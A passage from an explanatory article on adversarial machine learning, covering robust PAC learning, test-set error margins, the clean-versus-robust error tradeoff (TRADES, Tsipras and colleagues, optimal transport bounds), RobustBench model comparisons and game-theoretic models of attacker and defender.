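where the probability covers the draw of the training data and the random choices inside the defense algorithm, and γ is the tolerated chance of failure.

The clause matters if the spam-filter defender tosses the coin only once, during training, and deploys the fragile filter with probability 12.5 percent. Averaged over many training runs, the errors are again 4.5 and 16.9 percent, but each deployed filter has errors of either 5 and 5 percent or 1 and 100 percent. At thresholds of 5 and 10 percent, this defender wins 87.5 percent of the time, which is enough if γ is 20 percent but not if it is 5 percent.

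The clause resembles probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard definition of learning in theoretical computer science. In the robust version that Montasser and colleagues defined, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, its robust error under the ideal attack is within ε of the lowest in a given class of classifiers. The learner must do this for every data distribution, whereas the game fixes one. But if the best classifier in the class has a robust error of 60 percent, a PAC learner can succeed with an error close to 60 percent, while the defender in the game loses if δ_r is 50 percent.

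Montasser and colleagues also found that the choice of ℋ, the set of models the defender may deploy, can decide the outcome. For any sample size, they constructed a very simple class of classifiers, with a VC dimension of at most 1. The VC dimension is the usual measure of a class's complexity, and it is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With that many samples, every learner that must pick a single member of the class has at least a one-in-seven chance of a robust error above 12.5 percent, even though some member has a robust error of zero.

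In the basic construction, each classifier is wrong at a few hidden points near the training inputs or near inputs the learner hasn't seen, and no two classifiers share a hidden point. A majority vote among any three of them is therefore right everywhere. The vote isn't a member of the class, so a defender who must pick a single member can't use it.

They proved that a learner free to use such combinations can always succeed if the VC dimension is finite, but their method could need a number of examples exponential in that dimension. Montasser (2026) reduced this to a linear number in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* by training many classifiers on random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) then proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, up to constant factors, robust learning needs no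 more examples than ordinary learning, even if no classifier in the class is perfect.

These results measure how many examples the learner needs and don't account for computation. Each training run must find the classifier with the fewest robust errors on its sample, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network. Montasser also showed that some classes with VC dimension 10 require at least 2,047 such runs, however much data the learner has.

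### What a test set can show

Once M and P̃ are fixed, each test image yields a loss of 0 or 1, and the average estimates the error. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, limits how far off the estimate can be:

Pr[|measured error − true error| ≥ t] ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

For n = 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, the margin of error t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so a tester who measures a robust error of 49 percent can't conclude that the true error is below 50 percent. The margin is 6.1 points for 500 images and 0.6 points for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. To be 95 percent confident about both errors at once, a tester with 10,000 images needs a margin of about 1.5 points for each. Hoeffding's bound is cautious, and Kurakin and colleagues instead used the standard error, which is about 0.4 points for their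 ImageNet results.

The bound assumes that the tester didn't use the test images to choose M, and it applies only to the procedure the tester ran. Carlini and colleagues point out that sampling is enough to estimate average performance but not worst-case performance, because adding test images doesn't improve the search inside each T(x).

Testing one model, on however many images, also doesn't show how often the defense algorithm produces a winner. To estimate that, the tester has to train several models independently. If five models all win, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the algorithm wins at least 55 percent of the time. To conclude with the same confidence that it wins at least 95 percent of the time, the tester needs 59 wins in a row.

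Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how the lowest robust risk that any classifier could achieve on a training sample of n examples varies between samples. They prove two central limit theorems showing that the fluctuations of this risk approach a bell curve whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the width. In the first theorem, the curve is centered on the average over samples, which may differ from the risk on the full distribution. The second removes that gap, but only after adding random noise to the inputs.

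Both theorems replace the hard limit on changes with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance. Kim and Kwon show why with an example of three equally common classes, each concentrated at one point: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker may move a point by up to 1, measured as the sum of the horizontal and vertical moves. The attacker can therefore move all three points to (0, 0), where the best classifier can only guess and is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third point starts even slightly further left, the attacker can't move it anywhere the other two can be moved. The best classifier then has to guess only between the first two classes, and its error drops to one third. A risk that jumps like this can't converge smoothly as the sample grows.

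Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse a classifier fitted to the sample can be than the best one for the full distribution. For d ≥ 3 input values and n examples, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that factor has 925 digits. The PAC results are far more favorable because they compare the learner only with classifiers from a class of limited complexity. Kim and Kwon's bound also improves if the data occupy a region of much lower dimension.

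### Other winning rules

A total cost, which the Berkeley group used in 2010, ranks defenses without declaring any of them good enough. Another approach is to suppose that a share ρ of inputs is under attack and to judge a model by its overall error:

(1 − ρ) × C(M) + ρ × R(M) = C(M) + ρ × (R(M) − C(M))

The right-hand side is also a weighted sum of clean error and the extra error that attacks cause. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) propose minimizing a sum of this form, with a freely chosen weight λ in place of ρ.

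For the toy filter, the overall error in percent is 5 + (99ρ − 4) × q, where ρ is the share of messages under attack and q is the probability that the defender uses the fragile feature. To minimize this error, the defender should always use the feature if ρ is below about 4 percent and never use it if ρ is higher. Setting separate error thresholds can lead to a different choice. With thresholds of 4.8 percent for clean messages and 10 percent for attacked ones, the defender wins only if q is between 5 and 5.3 percent, even though no such mixture has a lower overall error than both always and never using the feature.

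Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, built a game around this overall measure, with costs and rewards for both players. Using published accuracies for the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, they found that the undefended network is better if less than about 17 percent of inputs are attacked. They think the real share may be as low as 1 percent. If so, a rational defender might deploy the undefended network, even though attacks cost almost nothing and a rational attacker would therefore attack every input within reach.

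That conclusion depends on their assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as one on an ordinary input, the break-even share falls from 17 percent to about 2 percent.

Goodfellow makes a similar comparison for ImageNet between an undefended network and two defended ones, M-PGD and ALP. ALP becomes preferable to the undefended network when the attack share reaches about 7.1 percent. M-PGD is more accurate than ALP on unaltered images but isn't the best choice at any attack share. Goodfellow cautions that the share can depend on the defender's choice, since attackers may target vulnerable models more often, and that a better attack could shift the break-even point.

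Some measures set no fixed limit on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe one, the average size of the smallest change that causes an error. This average can rank the wrong model higher for a given T. Suppose that every image requires a change of 10/255 to fool model A, while for model B half require 1/255 and half require 25/255. Model B has the better average, 13/255 against 10/255. But at a limit of 8/255, A makes no errors and B is wrong on half the images.

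Robey examines a measure that replaces the worst case with a quantile, so the model fails on an input only if more than a chosen share of the permitted changes would fool it. For some classes of classifiers, training for this measure requires far fewer examples than training for the worst case. The measure suits accidental disturbances better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker will look for the rare changes that it ignores.

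### When an alteration changes the correct label

The game compares the answer on an altered input with y, the correct label of the original, which makes sense only if the alteration doesn't change the correct label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack, and Suggala and colleagues use a fourth. Let c(x) be the correct label of x. The last column of the table assumes ten equally common classes and alterations that never change the correct label.

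| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Can a perfect classifier have errors under attack? | Error of a constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | M(x′) ≠ M(x) | Yes | 0% |
| Corrupted instance, used in the game | M(x′) ≠ c(x) | Yes | 90% |
| Error region | M(x′) ≠ c(x′) | No | 90% |
| Suggala and colleagues | M was right at x, c(x′) = c(x), and M(x′) is wrong | No | 0% |

The first three agree if the model is right on every original input and no permitted change alters the correct label. Otherwise they can differ widely. For example, Goodfellow's handwritten 4 and 9 are 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance, so an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 3 can turn the 4 into that 9. A perfect classifier would then correctly answer "9," but this counts as an error in the game.

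The game can also make a rule look robust when a few changes are enough to make it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only if every feature on a list is present. Suppose the correct rule lists two features and the learned rule lists those two and 18 others, with each feature present in half of all inputs. On average, it takes about ten changes to alter the learned rule's answer, but at most three to reach an input where that answer is wrong. Switching on the two features that matter makes the correct answer "yes," while the learned rule usually still answers "no." Under the game's definition, this isn't an error, because "no" was correct for the original input.

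Suggala and colleagues use a base classifier, such as human vision, to decide the correct label of an altered input. They proved that if the base classifier has the lowest possible clean error, so does every classifier that minimizes their weighted sum, which means robustness doesn't require giving up accuracy. This result depends heavily on the choice of base classifier. Suppose the base is the most accurate filter in the toy example, which is the fragile one. Flipping feature 2 then counts as changing the correct label, so the fragile filter has no adversarial errors by definition, even though it lets every disguised spam message through.

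Other definitions look different but are equivalent under certain conditions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) finds no universally agreed definition, but it identifies such conditions for several mathematical formulations, including one in which the attacker moves individual inputs and one in which the attacker moves the whole data distribution.

### Who sets the thresholds

Dai and colleagues describe δ_c and δ_r as errors that the task can tolerate, but they don't suggest values or say who should choose them. Neither player sets them in the five steps. If the defender could set them after the test, it could make them equal to the measured errors and win every time, so someone has to set them in advance, along with T.

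Costs are one possible basis for an error limit. In the payoff model of Samsinger and colleagues, a defender who earns 1 cent for each correct answer, loses 9 cents for each error and has negligible running costs needs at least 90 percent overall accuracy to break even. But this requirement limits only the overall error, which a defender can compute only if the attack share ρ is known. Two thresholds are more useful when ρ is unknown or the attacker controls it, because a defender who meets both has an overall error of at most (1 − ρ) × δ_c + ρ × δ_r for any ρ.

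The tolerable error also depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to study robustness. If the goal is to stop real attackers, the tolerable error depends on the damage an attacker can do. If it is to find rare failures in systems that must not fail, the tolerable error may be close to zero. If it is to compare machines with people, human performance sets the standard. In the small test by Bartoldson and colleagues, people got about 10 percent of AutoAttack's altered CIFAR-10 images wrong. If δ_r were set at 10 percent, no defense in RobustBench's ranking for the 8/255 limit would win.

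## Why low clean error and low robust error can conflict

In the toy spam filter, the more accurate feature was also the one the attacker could flip, so the defender couldn't lower one error without raising the other. Adversarial training similarly lowers the robust error of image classifiers but raises their clean error. Researchers disagree about whether this comes from the images themselves, which would make some pairs of thresholds impossible for any defender to meet, or from current training methods, in which case better methods could meet them.

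### Clean error plus boundary error

With the 0-1 loss and an attack space that includes the original input, a model can do one of three things on a test pair:

- misclassify the original input
- classify the original correctly but misclassify some permitted alteration of it
- classify the original and every permitted alteration correctly

The clean error is the share of pairs in the first group, and the robust error under the ideal attack is the share in the first two. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share in the second group the boundary error, because those inputs lie close to the boundary between two answers. Therefore

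robust error = clean error + boundary error

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the boundary error under PGD was 54.2 − 12.7 = 41.5 percent.

By the equation, a lower clean error also means a lower robust error if the boundary error stays the same. The two conflict only if correcting some inputs moves the decision boundary too close to other inputs.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this conflict with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the range is divided into stripes of width 0.1 whose correct labels alternate, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.1. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100 percent because the attacker can always move an input into a neighboring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same label has clean and robust errors of 50 percent, and no classifier has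 a lower robust error.

The perfect classifier loses only because this attacker changes the input enough to change its correct label. The usual limits on changes to images are meant to prevent this, so the example shows an unavoidable conflict only when T is too large for the task.

### Choosing a point with TRADES

Zhang and colleagues turned the two parts of the robust error into a training method called TRADES. It minimizes

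E[ L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ in T(x) of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes. The first term penalizes wrong answers on original inputs. The second compares the prediction on the original with the prediction on the most different permitted alteration, and does not use the label. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the importance of the second term.

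Suppose training could produce either of two models. Model A averages 0.2 on the first term and 1.5 on the second, and model B averages 0.5 and 0.6. With β = 0.1, the totals are 0.35 for A and 0.56 for B, so training selects A, the more accurate model. With β = 1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.1, so training selects B, whose predictions are more stable.

TRADES finds the altered image with PGD, starting from a slightly noisy copy of the original. At the original, the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so PGD would have no direction to move in.

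On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with ten different weights and attacked each version with 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. Their accuracies correspond to these errors:

| Weight β | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.4 | 12.1% | 46.4% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
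| 4 | 17.1% | 32.7% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 removes about 4.2 points of robust error for each point of clean error it adds. Raising it from 1 to 5 removes only about 1.1 points. At thresholds of 10 percent for clean error and 50 percent for robust error, the defender loses with all ten values of β. If the clean threshold rises to 18 percent, the defender wins with β = 4 but loses on clean error with β = 5.

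On handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the same increase from 0.1 to 5 lowered the robust error from 8.9 to 4.4 percent and raised the clean error by only a quarter of a percentage point. The size of the conflict therefore depends heavily on the data.

The second term of TRADES differs from the boundary error, which counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly. As *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, the term acts on every input, including those the model gets wrong. If the model calls a cat a dog, the term rewards calling every altered version of the image a dog as well. Part of the tradeoff in the table may therefore come from the training objective rather than from the images.

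### A distribution that forces a conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no training method can avoid the conflict. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

- Feature 1 equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random draw from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

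With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 2η against the label. This changes each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Feature 1 is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

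To derive the bound, let u be the chance that a classifier predicts the other label when feature 1 and the weak features point to the same label. Let v be the chance that it follows feature 1 when they point to different labels. Both are averages over the two labels. The attack changes which label the weak features point to, but it doesn't change u or v.

| | Feature 1 is right (probability p) | Feature 1 is wrong (probability 1 − p) |
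|---|---|---|
| No attack | Features agree on the correct label; classifier errs with chance u | Features disagree; classifier errs with chance v |
| Attack | Features disagree; classifier is right with chance v | Features agree on the wrong label; classifier is right with chance u |

The table gives

- clean error = p × u + (1 − p) × v
- accuracy under this attack = (1 − p) × u + p × v

Suppose the clean error is at most δ. Multiplying it by p/(1 − p) gives p²/(1 − p) × u + p × v. Since p is at least one half, this is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. The robust accuracy is therefore at most

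(p / (1 − p)) × δ

With p = 0.95, the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 percent and its robust error is at least 81 percent. At 96 percent clean accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy rises to 76 percent. A classifier that uses only feature 1 has 95 percent accuracy with or without the attack, which matches the bound at δ = 0.05.

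The tradeoff resembles the one for the toy filter. For each percentage point that the clean error falls below 5 percent, the robust error rises by at least 19 points. The proof also covers classifiers built with exact knowledge of the distribution, so more data or computation cannot remove the tradeoff.

The theorem does not show that photographs resemble this distribution, but Tsipras and colleagues offer some evidence that they partly do. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label was below a certain strength. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised one network's clean error from 7.8 percent to 10.4 percent at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, 13.5 percent at 4/255 and 20.4 percent at 8/255. This fits the idea that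 a stronger attacker makes more features unusable, but a training method that works poorly for larger changes could produce the same pattern.

People seem to avoid this conflict, since they recognize objects accurately and barely notice changes of 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust and fairly accurate, but not that a robust classifier can be as accurate as the best ordinary model.

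### The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the lowest possible robust error for any two equally common classes from the pairs of inputs that an attacker can make identical. If the attacker is allowed to alter a cat picture and a dog picture into the same image, a fixed classifier gives that image one label, so it gets at most one of the two pictures right under attack. When the attack space is a ball of radius ε, the attacker can do this to any two pictures that are at most 2ε apart.

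Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, matching an input from one class with an input from the other costs 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

lowest robust error = (1 − C) / 2

Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the attacker can move each by up to 1. Class A has points at 1, 3, 9 and 20, and class B has points at 2, 10, 14 and 30. The pairs at most 2 apart are 1 with 2, 3 with 2, and 9 with 10. The point at 2 can be matched only once, so at most two of the four matches can be between points this close. C is therefore 2/4, and the lowest robust error is 25 percent, or two of the eight points.

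A classifier reaches a robust error of 25 percent by answering "A" everywhere up to 10 and at 20, and "B" around 14 and 30. It gets the points at 2 and 10 wrong even without an attack, so its clean error is also 25 percent. A classifier that gets all eight original points right has no clean error, but the attacker can fool it on the points at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, so its robust error is at least 62.5 percent. If the attacker's limit were 0.4, no pair would be close enough to confuse, and a single classifier could bring both errors to zero.

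Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the problem for normally distributed data, where the conflict can be much milder than in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose one strong feature has a mean of 2 in one class and −2 in the other, and a hundred weak features have means of 0.2 and −0.2. Every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 can make the two classes identical in every weak feature, but can only shrink the strong feature's means to 1.8 and −1.8.

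| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest clean error, uses all features | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Lowest robust error, uses the strong feature only | 2.3% | 3.6% |

For real images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, measured the distance between every pair of images from different classes, and computed the optimal matching. Under ℓ2 limits, adversarially trained networks had a robust error above the theoretical minimum, and the gap widened as the limit increased. On CIFAR-10, training stopped converging at an ℓ2 limit of about 1.5, three times the usual limit. Under ℓ∞ limits, the classes were so far apart that Bhagoji and colleagues considered the bounds less interesting.

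Later work broadened the method. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives bounds from the geometry of the two classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to more than two classes and to losses such as cross-entropy.

### How far apart image classes lie

The best-known reply to the claim that the conflict is unavoidable relies on the wide separation between classes under ℓ∞ limits. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if every two inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart, some classifier has no clean error and no robust error at limit ε. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves a cat picture by up to ε, the picture stays within ε of the cats and at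 least ε from every other class. With slightly more separation, the cats are always the nearest class, so the classifier always answers "cat."

They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels:

| Data set | Attacker's limit ε | Separation needed, 2ε | Smallest distance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
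| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, and Restricted ImageNet also contained a few duplicated or very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff is "not intrinsic" to image classification. In their view, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply because its bell curves overlap, so its classes are not separated.

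The measurements support a narrower conclusion because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they cover samples, while the theorem concerns whole distributions. In high dimensions, samples can look well separated even if the distributions overlap. For example, in a sample of 50,000 from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, the closest two examples from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, and the test requires only 0.12. The sample would pass, although the conflict provably exists in the distribution it came from.

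The same problem affects the transport bound when researchers compute it from a sample. The best classifier for a sample can fit patterns that occur there by chance, so the lowest error on the sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest error on the full distribution. A high bound from a large sample would be evidence of an unavoidable conflict, but a bound of zero doesn't show that the conflict can be avoided.

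Yang and colleagues' result shows that a classifier can label these particular images both correctly and robustly. But their proof assumes that the classifier is built using every possible image of a cat or dog. A learner has only some of those images, and a new cat image may well be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat.

### Too little data or imperfect training

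A second group of replies focuses on the difficulty of classifying new images. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 99.8 percent of its training images correctly, and about 93 percent under ten-step PGD. On test images, those figures fell to 83.5 and 43.5 percent. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly points to poor generalization and stresses the amount of training data.

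Theory supports the idea that robustness needs more data. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described a problem in which a learner needs many more examples to be robust to ℓ∞ changes than to be accurate, although with unlimited data it can be both. Other theorists have attributed the conflict to limits on computation. The same year, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a problem in which a robust and accurate classifier exists but is computationally much harder to find than one that is only accurate.

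Better training can sometimes reduce both errors at once. Yang and colleagues added dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. For a network trained with TRADES at β = 6, the results were:

| Data set | Clean error, without → with dropout | Robust error under PGD, without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.2% → 6.5% | 41.9% → 36.8% |
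| CIFAR-10 | 15.5% → 15.3% | 51.4% → 47.7% |

So the networks without dropout were not at an unavoidable limit. But dropout didn't lower both errors with every method. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it lowered the clean error by 1.7 points but raised the robust error by 0.4 points. All of these CIFAR-10 networks also had clean errors well above the 6.2 percent of an ordinary network.

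More data has a larger effect. RobustBench's ranking includes two CIFAR-10 networks from the 2024 paper *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. One, trained only on the standard training images, has a clean error of 14.7 percent and a robust error of 42.9 percent under AutoAttack. The other has fewer layers but was also trained on 20 million synthetic images, and its errors are 7.8 and 32.3 percent. Even if other training details account for part of the difference, much of the first network's error was avoidable.

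These results don't show that enough data would remove the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training examples, adversarial training can improve accuracy on unaltered images, especially for handwritten digits. As they added data, ordinary training improved faster and became more accurate than adversarial training. Better data and methods improve both kinds of network, so an ordinary network may still be more accurate on unaltered images. The replies refute the claim that any particular robust model has reached the limit, but they don't show where the limit is.

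### The accuracy cost in current models

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, measures how large that lead is in practice. It covers all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings and compares the clean accuracy of each with that of ordinary models. Since no single comparison is ideal, it uses several:

- the best ordinary model, the median one and the median of the top ten, with and without models that used extra training data
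- the best ordinary model available by the year in which the robust model appeared
- an ordinary model with the same architecture or, if its accuracy is unknown, a similar one

The table gives the average difference in percentage points. A negative number means that the robust models are less accurate.

| Ranking | Robust models | Against best ordinary model | Against median ordinary model | Against same or similar architecture | Against exact same architecture |
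|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary model of its time hardly changes the first column of differences, because ordinary models were already close to their current best by 2020 on CIFAR-10 and by 2022 on ImageNet.

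Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model is useful to a company choosing what to deploy, but it overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself. The best CIFAR-10 model in the tables, at 99.5 percent accuracy, differs from most robust models in architecture as well as training. Comparing models with the same architecture removes about a third of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10. However, this second comparison may understate the loss, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ limit used extra training data that their ordinary counterparts may have lacked.

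A better-controlled test is to train the same architecture on the same images with and without adversarial training. In such tests on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, Yang and colleagues found a drop of 10.3 points, and Tsipras and colleagues found a drop of 12.6. The average drop of 7.9 points for exact architecture matches is at the lower end of that range.

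The averages also include some very weak defenses. Four of the 98 models in the first row have less than 2 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, but leaving them out would lower the average clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The ten most robust models in that ranking have much higher clean accuracy than average and trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points.

*VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model for the ℓ∞ limit, with 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean error is therefore 6.4 percent, its robust error under AutoAttack is 24.7 percent, and its boundary error is 18.3 percent. The defender would win at thresholds of 7 percent for clean error and 25 percent for robust error, but by less than the sampling error of a test with 10,000 images.

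RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and this reverses the result. MeanSparse adds an operation that suppresses small variations inside an already trained network, here the record model of Bartoldson and colleagues. An attack that accounts for this operation reduced the modified network's accuracy to 73.1 percent, slightly below the original network's 73.7 percent. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a drop for MeanSparse from 44.8 to 42.3 percent, again slightly below the original network. RobustBench therefore ranked the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026.

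| CIFAR-10 model | Clean error | Robust error, AutoAttack | Robust error, best known attack | Verdict at δ_c = 7%, δ_r = 30% | Verdict at δ_c = 5%, δ_r = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3% | 26.3% | 26.3% | Wins | Loses on clean error |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 26.9% | Wins | Loses on clean error |
| MixedNUTS, 2024 | 4.8% | 29.9% | 30.3% | Loses on robust error | Wins |
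| TRADES with β = 6, 2019 | 15.1% | 46.9% | 46.9% | Loses on both | Loses on both |
| Ordinary network | 5.2% | 100% | 100% | Loses on robust error | Loses on both |

The verdicts are based on the best known attack. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an accurate ordinary one, much as the toy filter mixed two features. It has a lower clean error than the models above it but a higher robust error. No model in the table wins at thresholds of 5 and 25 percent. But the leading models since 2019 have much lower clean and robust errors than TRADES, so much of the conflict in the older models was avoidable.

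The highest-ranked models in April 2026 all dated from 2024 or earlier. Later papers report smaller improvements. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), whose method cleans images before classifying them, describes its best robust accuracy as generally on par with that of leading methods that use no extra data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a 5-point gain in an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a set of standard attacks. The network still loses some clean accuracy, which the paper describes as a common tradeoff in adversarial training.

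## Who moves first, randomized play and equilibrium

RobustBench's ranking measures robust error against an attacker who moves second and uses the finished model to search for a harmful change. A defender could try to reduce the attacker's advantage from moving second by picking a classifier at random for each input. Whether this helps depends mainly on what the attacker can see and which classifiers the defender can build.

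### Two classifiers and two changes

Suppose the defender has to classify one picture of a cat, and the attacker may submit it in either of two altered versions, L or R. The defender has two classifiers. Version L fools only classifier 1, and version R fools only classifier 2. The defender's error is then:

| Defender uses | Attacker submits L | Attacker submits R |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 100% | 0% |
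| Classifier 2 | 0% | 100% |
| A coin toss between them | 50% | 50% |

If the defender commits to one classifier first, the attacker submits the version that fools it, and the error is 100 percent. This is the min-max order, in which the defender minimizes the error that the attacker will then maximize. If the attacker commits to one version first, the defender uses the other classifier, and the error is 0. This is the max-min order. The max-min error cannot exceed the min-max error, because a player who moves second can ignore what the first player did. Game theorists call the difference between the two errors the duality gap, and here it is 100 percentage points.

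Coin tosses close the gap, as they did in the penalty kick. A defender who chooses a classifier by coin toss has an error of 50 percent against either version, and an attacker who chooses a version by coin toss causes an error of 50 percent against either classifier. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so the two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is 50 percent.

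The result of the defender's coin toss must stay hidden until the attacker has submitted the picture. An attacker who sees it first again succeeds 100 percent of the time. In the single-attack game, a coin tossed during training doesn't help, because P̃ receives the finished model. If the model contains both classifiers and chooses between them with a new coin toss for every input, the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome. This is still weak protection against an attacker who can try again, since five submissions of version L have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

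The example also relies on two conditions: no permitted version fools both classifiers, and the defender has no third classifier that withstands both versions. The toy spam filter fails the second condition because feature 1 already withstands the attacker, so mixing in feature 2 only raised the robust error.

### Early models of spam and filters

The first game models of adversarial classification did not assume that one player's gain equals the other's loss. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, describe the 2004 model of Dalvi and colleagues as a single-round, non-zero-sum game. The spammer pays a cost for each altered message, and the defender always fits the altered data with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent. Dalvi and colleagues showed how to compute the spammer's best response with integer linear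 programming.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, let both players choose at the same time and didn't require one player's loss to be the other's gain. They gave conditions under which exactly one equilibrium exists. Uniqueness matters more here than in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value and a player can safely use a strategy from any of them. In their game, a defender who prepares for one equilibrium may do badly against an attacker who plays another. Roughly, the conditions require smooth, convex losses and a bounded, convex set of choices for each player. Each player's objective must also include a penalty for extreme choices, such as very large filter weights or very large changes to messages, and the penalties must be strong enough to outweigh the players' influence on each other. The result doesn't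 cover the 0-1 loss, which is neither smooth nor convex.

Neither model had randomized strategies. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) added them in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, where the filter and the spammer each draw a strategy from a probability distribution. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) class this as a restricted setting, one in which the attacker has a finite list or a parametrized family of strategies. In the single-attack game, the attacker can instead choose any point in T(x).

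### An equilibrium without randomness

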